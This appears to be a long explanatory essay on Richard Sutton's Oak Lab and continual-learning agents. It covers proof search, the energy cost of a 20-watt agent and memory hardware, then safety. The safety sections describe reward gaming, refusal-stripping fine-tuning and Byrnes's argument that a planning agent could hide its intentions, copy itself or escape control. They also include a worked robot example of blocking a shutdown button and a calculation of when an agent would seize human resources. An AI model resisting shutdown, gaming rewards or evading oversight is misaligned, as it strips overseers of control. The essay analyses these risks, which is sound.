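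A system that knows what each step in a proof does must still find the right sequence of steps. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 30 options at each one, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 11 trillion years. So the system also needs something like a value function, to judge which steps look promising long before the proof is finished. Sutton told Patel that a value function also explains how someone can spend ten years building a company, because each sign of progress raises the predicted chance of success and so rewards the step that led to it. Karpathy isn't convinced that people work this way, and thinks they use something other than reinforcement learning. Whatever the mechanism is, AI systems now have enough of this kind of judgement to do original mathematics.

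Programming is harder to classify. An agent fixing someone else's software often can't predict what a change will do. It makes a guess, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, so it gets feedback from its environment, much as an experimenter does. Silver and Sutton mention this kind of feedback as part of the move towards learning from experience. But each test takes seconds and the agent can undo its mistakes, whereas a drug trial takes years and nobody can rerun it on the same patients.

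Javed also wants to see new abstractions. He told Sequoia Capital that someone like Einstein, who changes how a field thinks, first absorbs what others know, then builds new concepts from experience and plans with them. He called this skill "totally missing" from current systems. The Riemann proof may be a counterexample, but it's hard to tell. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Javed will have to give up his claim if mathematicians find a powerful new concept in the code, but not if the proof turns out to be an enormous combination of known techniques.

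In the same interview, Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough", but said fluent language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no way of measuring this, so the number doesn't mean much. The estimate is more generous than the "small veneer" of a year earlier, but it probably leaves out some of what these systems do, since finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes more than fluent language.

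Sutton's thesis remains unrefuted only for discovery where nobody knows the rules in advance. There, a system has to test its ideas against the world, learn what its actions lead to, and keep what it learns long enough to build on it. Proofs can't show whether language models can do this. Stronger evidence against him would be a model with fixed weights that ran a materials laboratory for a year, learned from its own failed experiments and found a material that nobody had known how to look for.

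## The 20-watt target and the power AI uses now

An agent that tests its ideas in the physical world may have to carry its computer, and a robot can't carry a data centre. According to The Next Web, Oak Lab's "holy grail" is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain uses. A 20-watt device uses 20 joules every second, or 20 watt-hours (Wh) every hour. The target doesn't specify how often the agent acts, how many weights it uses each time or how precisely it stores them, and all three greatly affect the power it needs.

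Javed told Sequoia Capital that the target is "impossible" with current technology, because just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

A 20-watt machine may be able to store a model's weights, but reading and changing them on that much power is much harder. DRAM, the usual working memory, uses power just to hold data, because it stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away and has to be refreshed. Flash memory, which phones use for photos, keeps its contents with the power off.

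### Sutton's ten-year forecast

Sutton defended the timetable with Moore's law. He said that if computers improve twofold every 18 months, they will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a job that takes 2,000 watts today will take 20. The arithmetic is correct, since ten years contain 6.7 doublings and $2^{6.7}$ is about 100. But he and Javed were talking about "five to ten years", and five years at that rate give only a tenfold improvement.

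Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, and energy efficiency has improved more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. An earlier Epoch AI survey of 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023 found that efficiency doubled every three years for arithmetic with 32-bit numbers.

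| Time for efficiency to double | Improvement in ten years | 2,000 watts becomes | Years until 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (Sutton) | 100-fold | 20 watts | 10 |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 63 watts | 13 |
| 3 years | 10-fold | 200 watts | 20 |

The forecast also assumes that 2,000 watts would be enough today. When Lin asked about this, Javed said the right algorithm could do even better now. But nobody has demonstrated a trillion-parameter agent that learns in real time, at any level of power.

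NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do 990 trillion operations a second at 1.4 trillion per watt, so it draws about 700 watts. Chips of this type take only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and much of the rest goes on cooling. Running one H100 therefore takes about 1,800 watts in total, close to Sutton's starting point. But an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a trillion weights at one byte each would take 13 of them. Newer chips have more memory but also draw more power.

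### Reading a trillion weights

A trillion one-byte weights take up 8 trillion bits. Engineers measure the energy needed to fetch a bit in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM right beside the processor. Published figures for its energy use per bit vary. *HBFWeave* (2026) assumes 2.6 pJ for DRAM, and *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ for HBM3e, a recent type of HBM. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates 6.24 to 6.73 pJ for the newer HBM4 at one voltage setting.

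At 4 pJ per bit, reading every weight once costs

$$8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits} \times 4 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{J per bit} = 32\ \text{J}$$

Reading all the weights once would use the agent's whole energy budget for 1.6 seconds, before it did any arithmetic. The lowest and highest published figures give 1.0 and 2.7 seconds. Keen's Atari robot chose an action 15 times a second, and an agent that read all its weights that often would need 480 watts.

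Memory is improving more slowly than processors. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM4 and HBM3e would use almost exactly the same energy per bit at their top speeds, unless manufacturers lower HBM4's voltage further. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory speed rose only 17-fold. HBM also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Sutton's doubling every 18 months is therefore least plausible for memory, the part of the machine that matters most here.

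### The extra cost of learning

An agent that learns with IDBD, the 1992 algorithm behind Oak Lab's first research post, stores two extra numbers for each weight. To update all its weights, it has to read all three sets of numbers and write them back. If writing takes as much energy as reading, each of these six transfers takes 32 joules, and a full update takes 192 joules. On 20 watts, the agent could make one full update every 9.6 seconds.

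One byte per number is probably too little for this kind of learning. A byte has 256 possible values, so if a weight ranges from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.008 apart, and a change of 0.0001 would usually be lost in rounding. This would happen constantly, because Sutton wants most weights to have tiny step sizes. Rounding up or down at random keeps the average change correct but adds noise. With four bytes per number, a full update uses 768 joules, which is about 38 seconds of power at 20 watts.

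The agent can save most of this energy by using only a few weights at a time:

| Share of weights read and updated | Power at 15 updates a second, one-byte numbers | The same with four-byte numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,880 watts | 11,520 watts |
| 1% | 29 watts | 115 watts |
| 0.1% | 2.9 watts | 11.5 watts |

So the 20-watt target looks feasible for memory traffic if the agent accesses about a thousandth of its weights at each moment. That is still a billion weights, as many as a small language model has.

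The agent needs sparse features to get this saving, so that the computer can skip the outgoing weights of every feature that is exactly zero. Tiny step sizes don't produce it, because the computer has to read a weight's step size to check whether it is tiny. Many language models already do something similar to skipping. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of many small subnetworks, which limits both arithmetic and memory access. Skipping works best when weights that are used together are stored together, because DRAM opens a whole row of cells even if the processor needs only one byte.

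Planning would use more energy. The last case in the table leaves 8.5 watts for it. If each imagined step also reads a thousandth of the weights, at four bytes per weight, it uses 0.128 joules. The agent could then take about 66 imagined steps a second, or four per decision, unless it could reuse weights already on the processor. Planning in even the small two-room grid in Sutton's 2022 study took 2,520 look-ups.

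### Whether streaming learning saves energy

Oak Lab says learning without replay needs orders of magnitude less computing and energy than today's approach. Neither The Next Web nor BetaKit reports an energy measurement to support the claim, which depends heavily on what "today's approach" means.

The claim could well be true if the comparison is with reinforcement learning that uses replay. Keen's robot trained on each moment about four times, so dropping replay would save up to three quarters of that work. Kris De Asis's figure of 1/140 of the computation would mean a much larger saving.

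But pre-training a language model involves little replay, since the developer typically goes through most of the text only once or a few times. It also uses large batches, which spread the energy needed to read and write the weights over many tokens. Zyphra's test models made one update per 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the 768 joules for reading and writing a trillion weights and IDBD's extra numbers come to only 0.0015 joules per token.

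The arithmetic uses more energy. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which comes to 3.1 joules per token at the 0.52 pJ per operation that *HBFWeave* assumes. A streaming agent that updated every weight after every token would use about 250 times as much energy per token on the same hardware, nearly all of it to move numbers to and from memory.

Oak Lab's approach therefore has to save energy in some other way. It could use far fewer weights at a time, learn much more from each example, or run on different hardware. Sutton hopes for all three. He told Yicai in July that future agents will learn from short episodes with few examples, without relying on large amounts of reproducible data.

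### Moving the processor to the data

Sutton also told Yicai that conventional computers, which use the von Neumann architecture, are very inefficient because they constantly move data between memory and processor. He wants parallel hardware that leaves the data where it is, more like a brain, and expects an enormous gain in efficiency.

For an agent with a single stream of experience, the energy figures support him. The processor needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, one to multiply and one to add. For a trillion weights, those operations take about 1 joule, while fetching the weights from memory takes 32 joules.

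*RPU* breaks this energy use down. When data arrives in order, opening the memory cells takes only 0.18 pJ per bit, but moving a bit across a chip takes 0.2 pJ for every millimetre. A hundredfold cut from 4 pJ would leave 0.04 pJ, enough to move one bit a fifth of a millimetre, so the processor would have to be practically on top of the data.

His argument applies less well to the language models he criticises, because a data centre can fetch a weight once and use it for many conversations. With 100 conversations at a time, fetching a trillion weights uses 0.32 joules per token for each conversation, which is less than the arithmetic uses. This works because everyone shares the same fixed weights. If every user had an agent with its own changing weights, as Javed wants, much less could be shared.

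Chip designers are already moving memory and processing closer together:

- HBM4 has a bottom layer made with the same process as a processor, so it can do some computing inside the memory stack, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).
- Cerebras and Groq filled very large chips with SRAM, a fast memory that sits next to the arithmetic units but takes up a lot of space.
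- *RPU* proposes small memory stacks that use 1.45 pJ per bit. A full read would then take 11.6 joules, but each stack holds only 768 megabytes, so a trillion weights would need about 1,300 of them. The memory would also cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte.

None of these comes close to a hundredfold saving. More radical analogue designs store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and do the multiplication in the cell. This works well for fixed weights, but an agent that never stops learning has to change its weights constantly, and making millions of tiny, exact changes to such cells is difficult.

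Intel's Hala Point, a brain-inspired research machine from 2024, has 128 billion artificial connections and draws up to 2,600 watts. At that rate, a trillion connections would take about 20,000 watts, a thousand times the target. This estimate uses the machine's maximum power draw, and such chips use less when few of their units are active.

Even if moving data took no energy, the agent would still need sparse updates to run on 20 watts. Prediction, backpropagation and IDBD together take roughly 20 operations per weight. At 0.52 pJ per operation, updating a trillion weights 15 times a second would take about 156 watts.

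#### The trouble with flash

Flash solves the storage problem, and engineers now stack it like HBM. According to *Beyond Capacity* (2026), one stack can hold 512 gigabytes, so two would be enough for a trillion one-byte weights. Some designs put processors inside the flash. *FlashAccel* (2026) describes these designs as unsuitable for serving many users, but that wouldn't matter for an agent with one stream.

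Learning is much harder than reading on flash because it requires writing. *HBFWeave* assumes 8 picojoules per bit for reading, 100 for writing and 10 for erasing. A full read would take 64 joules and a full rewrite 880. Each write is also slow, typically taking around 100 microseconds, and *Beyond Capacity* warns that small writes can stall a running model.

Flash also wears out. *FlashAccel* estimates that the most durable type can survive about 55 rewrites a day for five years, or 100,000 in total. An agent that rewrote all its weights 15 times a second would wear it out in less than two hours. If the agent changed only a thousandth of its weights each time, with the wear spread evenly, the flash would last about 77 days. In practice it would fail sooner, because flash can be erased only in large blocks.

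A mixture might work, with the agent keeping its weights in flash, collecting recent changes in DRAM, and copying them to flash once a day. A daily rewrite would use 880 joules, an average of 0.01 watts, and stay well within the limit on wear. Sutton's many tiny step sizes would help, because most of the flash copy would remain nearly correct all day. The agent would still have to read from flash at twice the energy per bit, so it would need sparse features too.

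### Brains, chips and data centres

A human body at rest uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Sutton told Yicai that the brain uses about 60 watts, three times the usual estimate. The interview appeared in Chinese, so the figure may be a translation error.

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is about 100 times the number of weights Oak Lab wants. The target therefore allows about 100 times as much power per connection as the brain uses. If each synapse passes on one signal a second, a rough average, the brain uses about 0.2 pJ per signal. Fetching a one-byte weight from HBM takes 32 pJ. A synapse isn't the same as a weight, but the comparison shows that physics doesn't rule out the target.

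Comparing a brain with AI as people use it now means separating training, which a developer does before release, from serving, which happens each time someone uses the model. Watts suit things that run continuously:

| | Average power |
|---|---|
| Human brain, or Oak Lab's target | 20 watts |
| One H100 chip at full load | 700 watts |
| AI-focused data centres worldwide, 2025 | 18 gigawatts |
| All data centres worldwide, 2025 | 55 gigawatts |

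The last two figures come from the International Energy Agency's estimates of 155 and 485 terawatt-hours for the year, as reported in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but capacity grew throughout the year and data centres don't always use all of it. The world's 8 billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts, three times as much as all data centres.

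For a single task, energy is a better measure:

| | Energy | Time for a 20-watt brain to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Google's Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Standard request to an AI agent | 1.1 Wh | 3 minutes |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 Wh | 2.5 hours |
| Final training run of xAI's Grok 4 | 0.31 terawatt-hours | 1.8 million years |

These figures are rough, and the two for agents cover only the chips' electricity. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, note that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large systems run.

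Running a trained model already seems competitive with a brain in energy use on many tasks. If an agent uses 50 Wh on a task that would take a person an afternoon, it uses about as much energy as the person's brain would in that time, and far less than their whole body would.

A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years of growing up, and Grok 4's final training run used nearly 90,000 times as much. But xAI can copy the finished weights to as many servers as it likes, while every child has to learn to read separately. Spread over 100 million users, the training run comes to about 3 kilowatt-hours each.

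#### Learning in use

Oak Lab's agent would combine training and serving. Copying experienced agents, as Sutton proposes, would save energy on training, but serving would need more.

Running AI models for users probably accounts for most of AI's energy use, according to Our World in Data. Grok 4's final training run used energy equivalent to about 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. That figure understates the energy used in development because, as Ostrovsky explains, companies use many times as much computing on experiments and failed models as on final runs. Still, if running models for users takes most of the energy, ending repeated retraining would save less than half of the total.

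Running a model would also take more computation if it learned during use. Predicting takes about two operations per weight, while predicting and then learning takes about six, even without IDBD. An agent that learned from everything would need at least three times as much arithmetic as one with fixed weights, unless it could do the same job with a smaller or sparser network.

### The growth in training costs

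In its report on Oak Lab's funding, BetaKit wrote that the cost of training leading AI models has grown by around "2.4 percent" a year since 2016. The paper it linked to, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found that the cost grew 2.4 *times* a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Over seven years, that rate multiplies the cost by about 460, whereas growth of 2.4% a year would add 18%.

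The correct figure supports BetaKit's argument for cheaper methods much more strongly. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Very little of this money pays for electricity, though. In a detailed study of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, energy made up 2–6% of the development cost. Computing hardware made up 47–64%, and most of the rest went to research staff. Free electricity would have saved at most 6%. A method that needs less computation would save much more, because it also needs fewer chips. For investors hoping for cheaper AI, reducing computation matters more than reaching 20 watts.

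### Whether cheaper learning would lower total demand

Recent experience suggests that making AI more efficient wouldn't reduce its total electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, that increase would have required about 15 times as many of them.

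The mix of requests has changed too. Video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Generating text now takes so little energy that, according to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the electricity data centres currently use could produce more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) covered its latest warning in November.

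Economists call this a rebound effect. If a task needs a tenth of the energy, total use halves when people do it five times as often and doubles when they do it twenty times as often. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and the extra demand they attract have so far outweighed efficiency savings in AI.

Oak Lab's agent could have a particularly large rebound because it is meant to run all the time. At 20 watts, it would use 480 Wh a day, as much as 2,000 median Gemini prompts or about ten agent requests with reasoning. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would use far more energy after switching to a 20-watt agent, while a programmer who runs agents all day might use much less.

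A billion of these agents would draw 20 gigawatts, slightly more than AI-focused data centres drew on average in 2025. They would be spread over homes, phones and robots, so they would put less strain on the few local grids where data centres cluster. They could also sleep when nothing was happening, though they would then miss some of the experience they are supposed to learn from.

Each agent would also need at least a terabyte of memory, or 12 terabytes if it also stored IDBD's extra numbers, at four bytes per number. The agency expects the shortage of HBM to last until at least the end of 2027, so memory could limit the number of such agents well before electricity does.

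## Safety of an agent that never stops learning

If a billion people each had an agent that kept learning, there would soon be a billion different agents, and nobody would have tested any of them in its current form. An agent built on Sutton's OaK design would also set its own subtasks. Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that learning from experience would make AI safer in some ways. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody knows how to make such an agent care about people.

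### Testing something that keeps changing

Suppose a company tests its warehouse robot in 3,000 simulated encounters with people, and the robot never hits anyone. The company can then be 95% confident that the robot would hit someone in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters like these. If the robot's weights are fixed, that result holds as long as real encounters resemble the simulated ones. But a robot that updates its weights 15 times a second makes about 39 million updates in the month after the test that the test didn't cover.

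The company could repeat the test every day. Testing 1,000 robots with different weights would take 3 million encounters. At ten seconds of computing each, about 350 computers could run them in 24 hours, which a large company can afford. Cursor already tests every new version of its coding model, but all its users share one model, and they never get a version that failed. But a robot that learns all day could pick up a dangerous habit just after one test and keep it until the next.

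Engineers could also save the weights every night and go back to an old copy if something went wrong, though the robot would lose whatever it had learned since. Finding out why it changed would be harder, because BetaKit reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing data. If a robot starts passing too close to people, investigators will want to see the experience that taught it to do so. A company could keep a log of the robot's experience for them without training on it, though this would take some extra memory.

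Assistants with fixed weights have a milder version of this problem, since the notes they save about a user also change what they do. But a person can read the notes and delete a bad one.

### Whether safety training lasts

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though not as much. In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code.

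The finding about harmless data is probably the most relevant to Oak Lab, because most of what an agent experiences in use will be harmless. If it gets a dangerous request only once a year, it will almost never practise the refusal it learned long ago. Sutton's learned step sizes might protect that old knowledge, but both studies used ordinary fine-tuning, so neither tested this.

### Copies that learn different things

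In his interview with Patel, Sutton asked whether an agent that gets more computing power should use it to make itself more capable or to send out a copy to study something else, such as Indonesia, and report back. He wasn't sure, because the copy might have changed too much for the original to absorb what it had learned.

He also expects corruption to become a big concern. An agent that takes in knowledge from another mind could also take in viruses or hidden goals, and he said you could "lose your mind this way". He described this as a new kind of cybersecurity problem and didn't offer a solution.

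A company with 1,000 learning robots would have this problem on a small scale. If the robots pooled what they had learned every night, one robot's dangerous habit could spread to all of them by morning. If they didn't, the company would have 1,000 different systems to check.

### Aims nobody wrote down

An OaK agent makes subtasks from its own features, so its designers can't list them in advance. The main reward still has some influence, because in Sutton's reward-respecting subtasks the agent keeps collecting it while it practises. A robot that loses reward for hitting people will also lose it if it hits someone while practising how to reach its charger.

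But a reward covers only what its designers thought of. Suppose other robots often occupy the charger, and the agent sets itself the subtask of freeing it up. It might learn to block the others' path, and a reward for delivering parcels and not hitting people wouldn't discourage that. Some subtasks are useful for almost any reward. A robot can't deliver parcels when someone has switched it off, so avoiding the off switch could be a useful skill.

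Sutton would also like agents to have an aim that doesn't come from their users. He told Patel that they should be rewarded partly for coming to understand their environment better. In July 2026 he told Yicai that an agent able to measure its own learning progress and treat it as a reward would be transformative. He compares such an agent to a baby who gets bored with a toy after learning all it can from it, then moves on to another. A warehouse robot with this kind of reward would sometimes try things just to see what happened, and its designers would have to decide how much of this to allow around people.

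### Silver and Sutton's safety case

Silver and Sutton admit that learning from experience increases some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals by itself gives people fewer chances to intervene, so they would need to trust it a great deal. An agent that moves away from human ways of thinking may also be harder to understand. But Silver and Sutton also see three possible safety benefits.

One safety benefit of continual learning is that the agent can adapt. A fixed system may not register that a machine has broken or that a pandemic has changed how people live. An agent that keeps learning could work around the broken machine, and it could also notice that its behavior was upsetting people and stop. These benefits depend on the goals the agent has learned, though. If a delivery robot's speed limiter slowed its deliveries, the skill of working around broken hardware might also help it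 get around the limiter.

Silver and Sutton also think people could correct a bad reward over time, because user feedback would keep adjusting the mix of measurements behind it (heart rate, sleep and steps in their fitness example). In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern would change its reward long before that. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when someone games the system, but accept that such feedback can't guarantee perfect alignment between an agent's aims and what people want.

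Finally, real-world experience takes time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Even if AI designs a drug, for example, the trials can't finish overnight. The limit is much weaker for programming, which AI would need to do to improve its own software. Copies can also gather experience in parallel, so 1,000 robots collect nearly three years of it in a day.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes published his answer in April 2025. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, and he has worked full-time for years on how to make that kind of agent safe. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues roughly as follows:

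1. Designers can reward the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored highly by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming.
2. An agent can also learn the wrong aim from the right reward. It judges plans by its value function, which it learned from past rewards, and in a new situation the two may disagree. People often refuse an addictive drug that would feel good, because they don't want to become addicts. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.
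3. Today, developers deal with both problems by watching what the agent does, switching it off, changing something and trying again.
4. An agent that plans well enough will expect this and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer. From then on, the usual method fails.
5. Good behavior wouldn't be reassuring either. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up their behavior from human text. An agent that learns from measurements of the world has neither, so by default it would be kind only while kindness paid.
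6. Somebody therefore has to find a reward that makes an agent truly care about people, and nobody has.

Continual learning partly addresses the second step, because each new experience can correct the agent's value function. But the correction comes after the agent has acted, which is too late if its plan was to escape the developers' control or edit its own reward.

Byrnes says that in the fitness example, an agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could take the tracker away and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction could force him to say he was satisfied. Byrnes argues that letting feedback adjust the mix of measurements doesn't help if every possible mix rewards something dangerous.

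The warehouse robot can show why adjusting the mix may fail. Suppose it earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers, and workers have a button that subtracts 5 points when its driving frightens them. Driving slowly, it delivers 10 parcels an hour. Driving fast, it delivers 12, but somebody presses the button once an hour. It could also park a pallet in front of the button, which would reduce its deliveries by an average of half a parcel an hour because of the time it takes.

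| Behavior | Reward per hour, button costs 5 | Reward per hour, button costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives slowly | 10 | 10 |
| Drives fast | 7 | −8 |
| Drives fast and blocks the button | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The button works and the robot drives slowly unless the robot considers using the pallet to block the button. Blocking it is then the best choice, and a bigger penalty makes no difference because nobody can reach the button to impose it.

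In a real warehouse, the manager would see the pallet and move it. Byrnes accepts that such fixes will keep working for a while, and they worked for Cursor when its coding model gamed its rewards. The disagreement is about what happens once an agent can predict the manager's reaction. Byrnes supports the fourth and fifth steps with an argument rather than an experiment, and that argument doesn't justify his claim that a kind agent of this type would "all-but-certainly" be faking.

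His fifth step also applies better to Silver's company than to Oak Lab. Silver's agent won't learn from human text, but an Oak Lab agent could begin as a language model and acquire some human decency from its training data. That decency might not survive years of learning from reward, and the fine-tuning studies give some reason to worry about this.

Byrnes also considers giving the agent only short-term goals. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to resist a shutdown tomorrow, but it can't carry out the long-term plans Silver and Sutton want it for. He thinks a good solution probably exists and that Silver and Sutton are unusually well placed to look for it. In June 2025 he went further in *Foom & Doom 2*, arguing that open-ended autonomous learning will bring another set of severe alignment problems.

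Sutton had replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April, and Byrnes answered him there. In his talks and interviews since then, Sutton has mostly treated safety as a political question.

### Succession, cooperation and control

Sutton believes that digital intelligence or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now. He gave Patel a four-step argument:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
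2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He finds this exciting. In his account, the universe went from dust to stars to planets that can support life, and is now producing designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people will understand the minds they design and so be able to change them. He thinks we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

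The fourth step fits the history between humans and other animals, but it fits less well among humans, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries. The first step describes the present, and Sutton also wants to keep it true. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) argues against centralized control "based on fear/safety" and for decentralized cooperation, for both people and AIs.

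He explained why in a lecture in Singapore in June 2025. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said many calls for safety are really calls for central control, and that central authorities may abuse their power and become authoritarian. He considers cooperation the source of everything good in the world. He blames people, not AI, for the dangers, and wants to change the world AIs live in so that they naturally cooperate. By September, Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports, he was offering decentralized cooperation as a more robust alternative to a common purpose, since it doesn't require agents to share our goals to live peacefully with us.

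Sutton's support for open research is part of the same politics. He promised in Singapore that the Openmind Research Institute would make all its research freely available, so that no country could control it. He favoured Singapore for the institute's headquarters because some countries make AI institutes sign agreements to keep their work from certain other countries, and Singapore doesn't. Oak Lab's plan to patent some of its work is harder to reconcile with this openness.

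Sutton has a good point about power, since any authority able to stop AI research everywhere would be hard to hold to account. But cooperation between unequal parties isn't always in the stronger one's interest. Byrnes gives the example of European colonists in the Americas, who could have profited from trade but often profited more by killing or enslaving people and taking what they had.

Suppose an agent gains 3 a year from trading with people and discounts each later year by a factor of 0.9, so trade is worth 30 in total. If it could instead take everything they own for a single gain of 20, and gain nothing afterward, it would do better to keep trading. But if it could also earn 2.5 a year without them, starting the next year, taking everything would be worth 42.5. Other agents could make trade the better choice again by imposing a penalty of more than 12.5. Sutton's plan therefore needs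 agents that still depend on people, or other agents strong enough and willing to defend people. Byrnes would prefer agents that care about us even when we are no use to them, as most people care about their pets and retired parents.

Patel accepted all four steps of the succession argument but didn't agree that we should feel comfortable about the outcome. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so calling AIs our offspring doesn't make it safe to hand them power. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that someone in tsarist Russia who wanted change would still have wanted to know what kind. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values, but agreed that teaching general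 principles makes sense. He also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a succession nobody can prevent.

Byrnes also objects to a talk in which Sutton played down fears of AIs because the AIs "don't even exist yet". He points out that Sutton willingly reasons about what future AIs will be able to do. Byrnes doesn't think Sutton wants humans to die out. He suspects that Sutton sees only two choices, building superintelligence as fast as possible or setting up a permanent world dictatorship to ban it, although working on alignment first is another option.

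### A mind that doesn't drift

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said Oak Lab's biggest ambition is a mind that can keep training itself and stay coherent, rather than "drifting off into crazy land". He and Javed described a solution to forgetting, but no mechanism for keeping the mind as a whole coherent.

An agent that keeps learning can check its knowledge of the world against what happens. If a robot's model predicts that a door is open and the robot runs into it, the robot can use the error to correct the model. Only the reward provides a similar check on how the robot treats people, and the reward may be wrong.

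Continual backpropagation, the cure for lost plasticity, could remove a safety habit because it replaces units that haven't been useful lately. If a few units were useful only when a child ran into the warehouse, a robot making 15 updates a second with the settings from the *Nature* study could lose them within hours. Oak Lab would presumably choose different settings for a robot. Units that also help the robot avoid adults would be less likely to be replaced, because the robot would use them every day.

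The interviewers didn't ask about a safety plan. Lin came closest, wondering whether success would make humans irrelevant. Sutton said he didn't think that was true at all and that the world would become more exciting for people. Oak Lab doesn't appear to have published a safety policy. It has no product yet, so it may have little to test. But if Byrnes is right, the lab needs to find a safe reward before its agent becomes good at planning.
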